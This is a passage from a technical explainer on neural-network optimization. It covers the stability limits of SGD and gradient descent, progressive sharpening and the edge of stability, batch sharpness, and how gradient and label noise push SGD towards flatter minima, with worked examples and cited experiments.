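A limit on the Frobenius norm also restricts how many directions can be steep. Suppose η = 0.1, B = 4 and μ₀ = 1. SGD's limit on the norm is then 20, which is also GD's limit on the largest eigenvalue. GD could remain at a minimum with 100 directions of curvature 19, where the norm is 190. SGD could remain only if there were at most one such direction, because two already give a norm of 27. For a network with p parameters, GD's condition allows a norm of up to 2√p/η, whereas SGD's limit does not grow with p if μ₀ stays the same. With larger batches, SGD's limit on the norm restricts only the number of steep directions. At B = 100 the norm can reach 100, which adds nothing to the 2/η limit on any single curvature but still rules out more than 27 directions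 of curvature 19.

The bound is useful only if μ stays well above zero. Wu, Wang and Su prove that μ is at least 1 for linear networks with unlimited Gaussian data. For networks in which only the last layer learns, they prove a lower limit on μ that shrinks as the input dimension grows. The evidence for ordinary networks is experimental. In small convolutional networks, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold.

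They also tested whether noise alone can drive SGD away from a minimum. They used GD to find a minimum, then switched to SGD with the same learning rate, so that any instability had to come from the noise. SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps, both in small models and in the image networks VGG-19 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. It escapes this quickly because a higher loss strengthens the noise, which raises the loss further. Noise of fixed strength could increase the expected loss only linearly with time. In separate runs on CIFAR-10, the Frobenius norm of SGD's solutions came close to the bound, especially with small batches. This is good evidence that noise prevents SGD from remaining at some minima where GD could stay.

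*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, a 2023 follow-up, limits the trace of the Hessian to 2/η, regardless of the size of the network or data set. With η = 0.1, the curvatures could then add up to at most 20, whereas GD allows each one to be as high as 20.

### The exact threshold

The conditions above are exact only for one parameter. With more parameters, SGD can spread in several directions at once, and its spread in one direction can feed its spread in another. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, account for this by following the whole matrix M of average squared displacements and their cross-products. With q = (n − B)/(B(n − 1)), one step changes it to

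M − η(HM + MH) + η²[(1 − q)HMH + (q/n) Σᵢ HᵢMHᵢ]

The term with η pulls SGD back towards the minimum, and the term with η² pushes it away. Both are linear in M, so one can write them as matrices acting on the list of M's entries. Let C be the matrix for ½(HM + MH) and D the matrix for the expression in square brackets. SGD is stable in the directions with curvature if and only if

η ≤ 2/λ_max(C†D)

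Here λ_max means the largest eigenvalue, and C† is the inverse of C, leaving out the directions where C is zero. For GD, the formula reduces to 2/λ_max(H). For one parameter, it becomes η ≤ 2a/(a² + qs²), which is the condition of Wu, Ma and E rearranged. With a = 10, s = 20 and large n, the highest stable learning rates are:

| Batch size | Highest stable η |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.100 |
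| 16 | 0.160 |
| 64 | 0.188 |
| Full batch | 0.200 |

Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the threshold never falls as the batch grows, so a smaller batch may exclude more minima but never fewer. They also show that SGD has the same threshold as a procedure that takes a single-example step with probability q and a full-batch step otherwise. Since q is about 1/B, the difference from GD shrinks quickly as the batch grows. They trained small networks on MNIST with squared error, starting from large weights so that the nearest minimum was unstable. At batch sizes of about 32 and above, SGD ended at almost the same sharpness as GD.

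The result makes it doubtful that stability explains the whole gap that Keskar and colleagues found between batches of 256 and several thousand. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, write the one-parameter condition as a limit on curvature:

a ≤ 2/(η(1 + κ/B)), with κ = (s/a)²

At the Fashion-MNIST minimum in the escape experiment, non-uniformity was 2.6 times sharpness, so κ was about 6.8. This would lower the limit on sharpness by 63% at B = 4, but by less than 3% at B = 256. The estimate accounts for only the steepest direction, and networks with many steep directions could be more sensitive to batch size.

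Momentum changes the balance between step length and noise. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) derives the threshold for one parameter when each step keeps a fraction β of the previous one:

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β))

where σ² is the variance of the batch curvature. With the common choice β = 0.9, the first term falls by almost half and the second grows tenfold. In the example with B = 16, the highest stable η falls from 0.16 to 0.066, although for full-batch training it rises from 0.2 to 0.38.

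### Average and typical runs

The average squared distance from the minimum can grow even when a typical run is getting closer to it. In the case with one steep example in five, batches of three are unstable by this criterion because this average grows by a third at each step. Yet the typical run gets about 6% closer to the minimum per step. The average grows because of rare runs that draw several steep examples in a row.

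Chemnitz and Engel therefore use the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth rate of the logarithm of the distance. They prove that, for SGD with one example per step, the sign of this exponent determines whether training can converge to a minimum. A negative exponent is a weaker requirement than mean-square stability, so SGD can converge to some minima that the earlier conditions exclude. In theory, SGD might converge where GD cannot, but Mulayoff and Michaeli note that extensive experiments have not shown it converging far beyond GD's limit.

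### Where the quadratic approximation fails

Most of these results assume interpolation. If some training error remains, SGD keeps moving and cannot converge to a point. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that their threshold still determines whether this movement stays bounded in the curved directions, as long as no example's loss curves downwards. Schmid and Murray find an additional term without interpolation, but it changed the threshold by less than 1% in the network they tested.

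Replacing the loss with a quadratic is a more serious simplification. *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) compares the losses ½x² + ¼x⁴ and ½x² − ¼x⁴. Both have curvature 1 at x = 0, so GD's limit is η = 2 for both. Just above this limit, GD diverges on the first loss but settles into a small, stable oscillation on the second. If the learning rate later falls below 2, the oscillation dies out and GD converges to the minimum. Learning rates usually fall during training, so GD can still end at some minima whose curvature exceeds the limit set by the highest rate used.

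The quadratic approximation can also wrongly classify a minimum as stable for SGD. Mulayoff and Stich consider two training examples with losses ½x² + ¼x⁴ and ¼x². The averaged quadratic condition allows learning rates up to 2.4. But above 2, the expected distance from the minimum grows without limit, because repeated steps on the first example diverge faster than exponentially. They prove that SGD converges in expectation if it starts close enough to the minimum and every possible batch is stable by itself.

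The analysis does not carry over directly to cross-entropy. When a network fits every label, the curvature of this loss tends to zero as the network grows more confident, so there is no finite minimum with a fixed curvature to compare with 2/η. Wu, Ma and E therefore used squared error in their experiments.

Even where the approximation holds, stability only rules out some minima and does not determine which of the others training reaches. With η = 0.01, the limit on sharpness is 200. Wu, Ma and E found that GD ended at a sharpness of about 199 on two classes of CIFAR-10 and about 54 on Fashion-MNIST. Flatter minima existed in both cases, since GD found them with larger learning rates. Likewise, if GD with η = 0.1 starts close to (2, 0.5) in the two-parameter example, it converges to a nearby minimum, and the stability condition does not make it move along the curve to the flatter minimum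 at (1, 1).

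## Why does sharpness rise during training and then level off?

GD ended so close to its stability limit in the CIFAR-10 run of Wu, Ma and E because sharpness tends to rise during training until instability stops it. Stability alone does not explain this result.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked sharpness throughout full-batch training. In one run, they trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and a very low learning rate. Apart from a brief dip at the start, sharpness rose until training ended. They call this progressive sharpening and also found it in convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text. The effect is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, sharpness usually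 drops at the end of training, as the network's predictions become more confident.

The rise can be very large. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow, which is GD with infinitely small steps, on a VGG image network, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To keep 2/η above that peak, GD would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, which lowers 2/η to 12.5, GD finished in 329 steps. The network could therefore fit the data without most of the sharpness that gradient flow produced.

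With an ordinary learning rate η, sharpness reaches 2/η partway through training. In a run with η = 0.01, where that threshold is 200, the parameters then began to swing back and forth along the direction of highest curvature, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. The swings would have kept growing on a quadratic loss, but in this run they stayed bounded, the loss resumed its uneven decline, and sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

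In many of the networks, runs with different learning rates followed almost the same path until each reached its own sharpness limit, so the learning rate had little effect on sharpness before then. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate η from 2/200 to 2/300 at the edge of stability, sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

Nobody has a general explanation of progressive sharpening. Some of it is unavoidable, as when GD starts near zero in the two-parameter example. But unavoidable sharpening cannot explain the rise to 2,227.6 in a network that also trains with a sharpness limit of 12.5.

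### How the swings lower sharpness

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why gradient descent does not diverge at the edge of stability. Suppose the parameters are a distance x from the bottom of a valley along its steepest direction, u. This displacement adds about ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. This increase is larger where the valley is narrower, so the gradient gains a component ½x²∇S. Gradient descent steps against this component, which lowers the sharpness.

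This effect comes from the third derivative of the loss, which describes how curvature changes from place to place. A quadratic approximation treats the curvature as constant, so it misses the effect. Damian and colleagues use the identity ∇S = ∇³L(u, u), which holds when the largest eigenvalue is unique.

In the two-parameter example, one GD step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(ab − 1)². On the curve of minima, where ab = 1, this factor is 1, so a² − b² stays the same. If GD keeps overshooting the curve by moderate amounts, each step brings a² and b² closer together, which moves GD towards the flat minima. This is how GD with η = 0.038 moves from near (10, 0.1) to a flatter minimum.

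Damian and colleagues reduce the dynamics to two numbers, the displacement x and the excess of sharpness over the limit, y = S − 2/η:

x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which ordinary descent raises sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² is the strength of the stabilising effect. The equations produce a cycle with four stages:

1. While x is small, sharpness rises by ηα per step.
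2. When sharpness exceeds 2/η, x changes sign at each step and grows. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 210, it grows by 10% per step, or about tenfold in 24 steps.
3. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the stabilising effect outweighs progressive sharpening, and sharpness starts to fall.
4. Sharpness drops below 2/η and the swings shrink. When x² is below 2α/β again, sharpness resumes its rise.

In experiments by Damian and colleagues, the cycles died down after a few rounds. The size of the swings settled near √(2α/β) and sharpness near 2/η, while GD continued to lower the loss in other directions. Apart from the swings, GD follows the path of an algorithm that minimises L subject to S ≤ 2/η. They prove this for a limited number of steps. Their full equations closely predicted the loss and sharpness of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer.

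The theory assumes progressive sharpening (α > 0), so it explains why sharpness levels off but not why it rises. It also assumes that only one direction is unstable. In practice, several of the largest eigenvalues reach 2/η one after another, and the dynamics then look much more chaotic. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simple function on which GD behaves in the same way, and explains why sharpness ends just below 2/η.

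### Batch sharpness

Under SGD, the sharpness of the full training loss does not always settle, and Cohen and colleagues could not predict its level from the learning rate and batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found a different quantity that settles near 2/η. Let g_B and H_B be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch B. Then

batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

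where the averages run over random batches. This is the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches with large gradients. One SGD step changes the loss on its own batch by about

−η‖g_B‖² + ½η² g_Bᵀ H_B g_B

On average, a step lowers the loss on the batch that produced it when batch sharpness is below 2/η and raises that loss when batch sharpness is above 2/η. At 2/η, the average change is zero.

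Batch sharpness can be much higher than full-batch sharpness. In the earlier one-parameter case, where one example in five has curvature 50 and the rest have none, full-batch sharpness is 10. With a batch size of one, only the steep examples have a nonzero gradient, so batch sharpness is 50. This equals 2/η when η = 0.04, the exact stability limit found earlier.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. At every batch size, batch sharpness rose and then hovered near 2/η. Full-batch sharpness also stopped rising at that point, but at a lower level. This level was lower for smaller batches and approached that of gradient descent when batches were large enough.

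### Two kinds of oscillation

SGD with a constant learning rate η keeps fluctuating even where the curvature is low enough for stable training, because different batches have different gradients. Suppose each example has the loss ½(x − cᵢ)², with its own target cᵢ. The curvature is 1 everywhere, and SGD fluctuates around the mean target for any η below 2. Once its average loss stops changing, the average of g_Bᵀ H g_B is 2/η times the average of ‖∇L‖², where g_B is the batch gradient and H is the full-batch Hessian. So the ratio of these two averages can equal 2/η even when the curvature hasn't adapted to the learning rate.

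Andreyev and Beneventano therefore distinguish noise-driven from curvature-driven oscillation, and tell them apart by raising η or reducing the batch size during training. If noise drives the oscillation, the swings become somewhat larger and soon settle again. If the curvature is at its limit, the change causes a "catapult", in which the loss spikes and the parameters leave the region before training settles elsewhere.

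In their networks, the ratio of g_Bᵀ H g_B to ‖∇L‖² was near 2/η through most of training, including while sharpness was still rising. Raising η or reducing the batch size triggered catapults only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Reducing the batch size could trigger one even though full-batch sharpness was below 2/η and the full-batch loss surface doesn't depend on batch size. This is good evidence that full-batch sharpness is not what limits SGD. Lowering η or increasing the batch size restarted progressive sharpening.

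They also state a theorem that, on quadratic losses, SGD is unstable if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a correction proportional to η. Some correction is necessary, because in the one-parameter case with batches of four and η = 0.09, batch sharpness is 23.75, above 2/η = 22.2, yet the average squared distance from the minimum shrinks by 18% per step. The evidence therefore supports batch sharpness more as an empirical marker of the edge of stability than as an exact stability criterion.

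### Why noise lowers the plateau

Batch sharpness does not by itself determine where full-batch sharpness will settle. Liao and colleagues derive a level by adding noise to the equations of Damian and colleagues. Let ζ be the gradient noise along the steepest direction and σ² its variance. The displacement now follows

x ← −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

and the equation for y is unchanged on average. For sharpness to stay level, the stabilising effect has to cancel progressive sharpening, which requires E[x²] = 2α/β, as without noise. For the size of the swings to stay level as well,

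E[x²] = (1 + ηȳ)² E[x²] + η²σ²

where ȳ is the average of y. This step treats x² and y as uncorrelated. Dropping the small term in ȳ² and solving gives ȳ = −ηβσ²/(4α), so sharpness settles below 2/η by

ΔS = ηβσ²/(4α)

Progressive sharpening stops only when the weights oscillate widely enough to counteract it. Noise in SGD causes some of this oscillation, so less has to come from instability, and sharpness levels off at a lower value than it would without noise.

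Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and η = 0.01, so 2/η was 200. They measured the gap from the level gradient descent actually reached.

| Network | Batch size | Sharpness under SGD | Sharpness under GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 50 | 190.8 | 207.8 |
| Fully connected | 100 | about 200 | about 208 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 | 207.4 | 207.8 |
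| Convolutional | 50 | about 131 | about 202 |

In the fully connected network, the gap was only about 4% at a batch size of 100 and 8% at 50. Keskar and colleagues found large-batch minima roughly 9 to 220 times as sharp as small-batch minima, though they used a different measure of sharpness and trained with cross-entropy. A gap of a few per cent would not account for differences of that size.

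The formula predicts that the gap is proportional to 1/B if α and β stay the same. The measured gap varied as B^(−1.27) and the measured noise variance as B^(−1.21), so the gap was roughly proportional to the noise variance. Part of the departure from 1/B may come from sampling without replacement, which makes the noise variance proportional to 1/B − 1/n. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law across their networks.

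These tests examine how the gap scales, not its absolute size. The formula needs a positive α on the smoothed path that SGD swings around, but Liao and colleagues measured α at SGD's actual positions, where it was often negative. The tests also don't clearly confirm the predicted dependence on the learning rate. With α, β and σ² fixed, the gap should grow with η, but at a batch size of 200 it fell from 4.27 at η = 0.005 to 2.29 at η = 0.02. Liao and colleagues attribute this to α and β changing with the learning rate, which is plausible but means that the formula cannot predict the gap from the settings alone.

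Their measurements of batch sharpness also fit the earlier account only loosely. In the fully connected network with a batch size of 100, batch sharpness was about 183, which was lower than full-batch sharpness and further from 2/η. They estimated it from 30 batches by averaging the ratio for each batch. This gives less weight to large gradients than the definition above, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

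The two papers also explain the effect of small batches differently. Liao and colleagues' explanation requires only gradient noise along the steepest direction, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano emphasise that the Hessian differs from batch to batch. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch GD plus different kinds of artificial noise. Random reweighting of the examples, which also varies the Hessian, kept sharpness well below 2/η. Noise of equal strength in all directions and noise without correlations between parameters did not. But these two kinds of noise probably put less noise along the steepest direction than SGD does, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

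Cross-entropy is a more serious limitation, since most practical classifiers use it. When Liao and colleagues trained their convolutional network with cross-entropy, sharpness peaked at about 85 to 105 and then fell to between 14 and 18, far below the limit of 200. Batch size made no meaningful difference. However, Cohen and colleagues observed the edge of stability with cross-entropy in other runs, so using cross-entropy does not by itself rule it out.

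### Momentum at the edge

Momentum lowers the plateau for small batches and raises it for large ones. Let m be the fraction of the previous step that momentum keeps (β in the earlier stability formula). *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − m)/η with small batches and 2(1 + m)/η with large ones. With η = 0.005 and m = 0.9, these levels are 40 and 760, compared with 400 without momentum.

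With momentum m and small batches, each gradient keeps moving the parameters in later steps, so its total effect equals that of a step of length η/(1 − m). In one comparison at batch size 4, momentum of 0.9 with η = 0.001 gave about the same full-batch sharpness as plain SGD with η = 0.01, though the two runs took different paths through parameter space. In these experiments on 8,000 images, "small" meant batches of at most 16, and a wide range of batch sizes gave intermediate levels of sharpness. The paper places much of practical CIFAR-10 training in that intermediate range.

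Raising m partway through a small-batch run triggered a catapult, as one would expect if the run was already at its limit. No theorem directly links batch sharpness to instability when momentum is used, and the experiments cover only image classifiers up to the size of ResNet18.

### A ceiling or a preference?

Huang and Deng argue that these findings support the flat-minima view. Full-batch GD drives sharpness up to 2/η, but mini-batch noise usually stabilises training at a lower sharpness, so SGD tends to find flatter solutions than GD at the same learning rate. They connect this with the idea that SGD favours regions where many nearby parameter settings also have low loss.

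The comparison between SGD and GD is sound for the networks in these experiments, but it shows only that instability limits sharpness. An algorithm that favoured flat regions would move towards them even when training was stable. In these runs, sharpness rises until instability stops it, and rises again as soon as a lower learning rate or a larger batch raises the limit. A network can therefore finish much sharper than it began and still be flatter than one trained with a lower learning rate or larger batches.

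The two readings also predict different behaviour below the limit. If the learning rate and batch size only impose a ceiling, they should have little effect on training below it. This fits the GD runs, which followed the same early path at different learning rates, and the cross-entropy run in which batch size made no difference.

SGD, however, can push sharpness down even before it reaches the limit. In Liao and colleagues' equations, noise keeps x² above zero at any sharpness, so there is always some downward push. If σ² and β are fixed, the push is about 5 times as strong at 95% of the limit as at half of it, and about 25 times as strong at 99%. Damian and colleagues suggest something similar for SGD with label noise, where a penalty on curvature grows without bound as sharpness approaches 2/η. Such a push is a real preference for flatness, though a weak one far from the limit, and Huang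 and Deng acknowledge that some kinds of label noise reverse its direction.

Progressive sharpening can hide this push for most of training. But α is proportional to the gradient of the training loss, so progressive sharpening fades as the loss approaches its minimum. If gradient noise remains then, even a weak push can determine where the parameters go.

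## Where does SGD move once the training loss is close to its minimum?

Near a set of minima, the gradient of the training loss is small and hardly moves the parameters along the set. The finite step size and any remaining gradient noise have effects that are too weak to notice earlier in training, but here they can determine where the parameters end up.

### The modified loss of gradient descent

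One GD step moves the parameters by −η∇L. If gradient flow, with its infinitely small steps, runs for the same time η, the gradient changes along the way. The flow therefore moves the parameters by

−η∇L + ½η²H∇L + terms of order η³

GD misses the second term because it uses only the gradient at the start of the step. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, found another loss whose flow matches GD more closely. Since H∇L = ½∇‖∇L‖², this modified loss is

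L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

After one step, gradient descent differs from gradient flow on the modified loss by O(η³), compared with O(η²) for gradient flow on L. The added penalty favours paths where the loss surface is less steep.

In the two-parameter example, the error is r = ab − y, with target y = 1. The squared gradient is r²(a² + b²), so the penalty equals (η/2)(a² + b²)L. With η = 0.1, the penalty adds 21% to the loss near (2, 0.5) and 10% near (1, 1). At equal loss, GD is therefore biased towards the flatter part of the curve. Barrett and Dherin simulated this model and found that larger learning rates led to minima with smaller a² + b².

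The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Barrett and Dherin prove that local minima of L are also local minima of the modified loss, and they stress that the penalty does not help GD escape from them. The penalty can change which minimum GD reaches, but it does not move GD after that.

They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST. Those trained with higher learning rates had gentler slopes around their solutions and better test accuracy. Because a higher learning rate has other effects too, they separately added the penalty to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This raised test accuracy by more than 12%.

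### What random batches add

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD. They consider one epoch, in which SGD uses each of m batches once, and average over all orders of the batches. On average, the gradient of a batch reflects the effect of half the other batches' steps, but never the effect of its own step. Correcting for this gives the modified loss

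L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. The penalty has two parts, because

(1/m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖² = ‖∇L‖² + (1/m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖²

The first part is the penalty that GD already has. The second is the variance of the gradient between batches. If the examples are assigned to batches at random, the variance part of the modified loss averages

(η/4B) · (n − B)/(n − 1) · Tr(K)

where K is again the covariance of the individual examples' gradients. This is proportional to η/B when batches are small, and it disappears when the batch is the whole data set.

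For squared error close to interpolation, K is roughly 2L · H, so the variance penalty is about (η/2B) · L · Tr(H). This biases SGD towards a low Hessian trace, but the bias weakens in proportion as the loss falls.

Smith and colleagues tested the modified loss on a small Wide-ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. Without an explicit penalty, test accuracy was best at η = 1/64, 16 times the learning rate that gave the best training accuracy. They then added the penalty explicitly, with an adjustable coefficient in place of η, and trained at a low learning rate of 1/512. The best coefficient was also 1/64. With this penalty in the loss, the same learning rate was best for both training and test accuracy, so a higher one no longer helped test accuracy.

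In a further experiment, they took n short steps on each batch before drawing the next. If each step has size η/n, the random motion in the SDE description stays the same to first order, but the penalty shrinks by a factor of n. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16. This is evidence against the view that η/B alone determines how well SGD generalises.

The theory has weaker support than these results suggest. It assumes that mη is small, but training on 50,000 images in batches of 32 with η = 1/64 gives mη ≈ 24. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme and note that it leaves out the oscillations that occur near instability. Their analysis also describes the average path and ignores the spread of individual runs. The experiments measured accuracy and gradient size, so they do not show that the solutions had a flatter Hessian. Geiping and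 colleagues later matched SGD's accuracy by adding a similar penalty to full-batch training.

### The drift in the two-parameter example

In the two-parameter example, we can calculate how much GD moves along the set of minima. The difference a² − b² measures the imbalance between the two parameters and is zero at the flattest minima. Gradient flow never changes this difference, but one GD step multiplies it by exactly 1 − η²r², as noted earlier. Each step therefore reduces the imbalance a little, provided that r is not zero and η|r| is small.

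Without noise, r soon reaches zero and the imbalance stops shrinking. For example, if GD starts at (2, 0.55) with η = 0.1, r is initially 0.1 and falls by over 40% per step. GD removes about 0.015% of the imbalance in total, so it ends almost exactly where gradient flow would.

Now suppose that each step adds a fresh random error of +0.5 or −0.5 to the target. The error that determines the step is now about 0.5 in size even on the curve ab = 1. Each step multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − 0.1² · 0.5² = 0.9975, which halves it every 277 steps:

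| Steps | Imbalance a² − b² | Nearest minimum (a, b) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 |
| 277 | 1.88 | (1.52, 0.66) | 2.74 |
| 554 | 0.94 | (1.25, 0.80) | 2.21 |
| 831 | 0.47 | (1.12, 0.89) | 2.05 |

SGD crosses no barrier on the way, and every minimum it passes through is stable at this learning rate. This is a preference for flatness in the full sense, because the parameters keep moving towards the flattest minimum even though nothing forces them to leave each one.

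The estimate of 277 steps for the first halving is too high because the noise also makes ab fluctuate around 1. This enlarges the average squared error by a factor of about 2/(2 − η(a² + b²)), which shortens the estimate to about 230 steps. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) derives a finite-step rate for the same kind of model, and this rate is also higher than the small-step rate. Near (1, 1), both calculations give a factor of 1/(1 − η), or 1.11 here.

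The drift slows sharply with smaller steps or larger batches. Its rate depends on η², so at η = 0.01 each halving takes about 27,700 steps. If every step averages the random errors of B targets, each halving takes B times as many steps. With η = 0.1 and B = 128, that is about 35,000 steps, or 90 passes through a training set of 50,000 examples.

### Why noise with no direction causes a steady drift

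With label noise, SGD moves in a consistent direction along the set of minima, even though the noise has zero mean. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) explained why in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*.

In a direction with curvature λ, the gradient pulls the parameters back towards the set of minima while the noise pushes them away. The displacement eventually fluctuates with some variance v, which adds ½vλ to the average loss. These fluctuations give the gradient a component towards flatter regions, as do the fluctuations that instability sustains at the edge of stability. No force along the set opposes this component, so its effect accumulates over many steps.

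For squared error with label noise of variance σ², the noise covariance at a zero-error minimum is σ²H/B. The push and the pull are then both proportional to λ, and v = ησ²/(2B) in every curved direction for small η. Adding up the contributions gives an effective penalty of

(ησ²/4B) · Tr(H)

The variance part of the modified loss has the same value when K = σ²H. The two derivations assume different ways of drawing batches, so their agreement in this case is a useful check. In the two-parameter example with B = 1, the penalty shrinks the imbalance by a fraction η²σ² per step, as in the exact calculation.

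### Theorems about label noise

Blanc and colleagues proved the first general result. At a zero-error minimum, the Hessian trace of the usual squared-error loss equals the average of ‖∇fᵢ‖², where fᵢ is the network's output on example i. SGD with label noise moves away from the minimum and lowers this average if it has a nonzero slope along the set of minima, and stays nearby if the slope is zero. The result covers networks of any width and depth with smooth activation functions, but only over a short distance, of order η^0.4 in η^(−1.6) steps. Ignoring constants, a learning rate of η = 0.01 gives a distance of 0.16 in about 1,600 steps.

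Their experiments suggest that the drift goes much further. In one, they tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. SGD quickly fitted the measurements with or without label noise. The test error stayed large without label noise, but with it the error fell to zero over a time proportional to 1/η². In another, they fitted a two-layer ReLU network to 12 points on a line. Label noise led to simple curves from every random start, while the curves without it were more complicated and depended on the start.

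The effect requires at least two trainable layers. When only one layer is trained, ∇fᵢ does not depend on the parameters, so the trace is the same at every zero-error minimum and SGD has no flatter region to drift towards.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result from a short stretch of the path to the whole of it. They prove that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of

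L + (ησ²/B) · R, where R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

and λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The theorem requires smooth network outputs, a learning rate safely below the stability limit, a loss that is not too flat close to its minima, and a starting point near a global minimum. A stationary point is a place where the combined loss has no slope. It need not be the flattest minimum.

For SGD with label noise, R is about a quarter of the trace when η is small. At larger η, R penalises high curvature more heavily than the trace formula does, especially near the stability limit. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 1 then contributes 0.26 to R, close to the formula's 0.25, but a curvature of 19 contributes 15.0 instead of 4.75. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the coefficient of R by ten.

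Damian and colleagues tested the theory with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They started from two networks that classified all training images correctly but generalised poorly. The first, trained with full-batch GD, had 76% test accuracy. The second had only 48%, because they had first trained it to memorise random labels. They then continued training both with SGD at a batch size of 256, randomly changing each label with probability 0.2. In both runs, the Hessian trace fell and test accuracy rose. The first network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it.

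This is good evidence that label noise moves large networks a long way towards flatter solutions. It is weaker evidence that flatness caused the higher accuracy, since flatness and accuracy both changed over the same run. The experiment also used cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero.

### Which measure of flatness falls

The shape of the noise determines what the drift minimises. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derive the drift for any noise covariance. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank, and that gradient flow from any nearby point leads to the surface. Under these assumptions, as η tends to zero, SGD's position after T/η² steps converges in distribution to the solution of an SDE on the surface, provided the solution stays in the region where the assumptions hold.

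When the step size η is small, the drift is much faster than crossing barriers. Li and colleagues note that jumping between basins should take a number of steps exponential in 1/η. Ignoring constants, at η = 0.01 the drift takes 10,000 steps and a jump takes e¹⁰⁰.

With label noise, the random term in the SDE vanishes and the parameters move steadily towards a lower Hessian trace. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, they move randomly along the surface but also drift towards a lower sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues, which is equivalent to a lower product. This drift arises because uniform noise causes smaller fluctuations in steeper directions, with variance inversely proportional to the eigenvalue. For example, suppose one minimum has nonzero eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and another has 2 and 2. Label noise favours the second, which has the lower trace (4 rather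 than 10.1), while uniform noise favours the first, which has the lower product (1 rather than 4).

For other kinds of noise, the drift may not minimise any fixed quantity. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes SGD as reducing the Hessian weighted by the noise at the current parameters, as if that noise were constant. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which minibatch SGD circles forever. Xu and colleagues show that label noise can drive SGD towards sharper minima when it is stronger on some outputs than on others.

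Li and colleagues also give a case in which the drift provably improves generalisation. The task is linear regression with d inputs, only κ of which matter. Each weight has the form wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², and SGD trains u and v. When the inputs are ±1, the Hessian trace is proportional to the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ² over all the weights. For a given wⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, where it equals |wⱼ|. The flattest solution therefore has the smallest sum of absolute weights, and minimising that sum is a well-known way to find sparse solutions.

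From almost any starting point, SGD with label noise and a small enough learning rate finds the correct weights from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. GD started from very large, equal values of u and v needs a number of examples proportional to d. With d = 10,000 and κ = 10, κ ln d is about 92. But SGD has this advantage because the parameterisation makes flat solutions sparse and the true solution is sparse too.

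### When the noise disappears

These flattening results all depend on noise that persists at the minima, but the noise of ordinary SGD vanishes when the model fits every training example exactly. If Damian and colleagues had used squared error and started from an exact zero-loss solution, minibatch SGD without label noise would not have moved.

Wrong labels in the data set are not enough to change this, because a large network can fit them exactly, after which they contribute no noise. The theorems assume a new random error in the labels at every step. Blanc and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set that contains each input twice, with its label moved up in one copy and down in the other, so that no network can fit both. They suggest, but do not prove, that ordinary data might have a similar effect if it is so hard to fit that the updates stay large for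 a long time.

Without persistent noise, SGD can drift only while some training error remains. In the two-parameter example, the total change in the logarithm of the imbalance is about η² times the sum of r² over all steps. If r falls by a constant factor per step, this sum is finite, and the drift ends before SGD reaches the flattest minimum. SGD drifts further if the loss stays high for longer.

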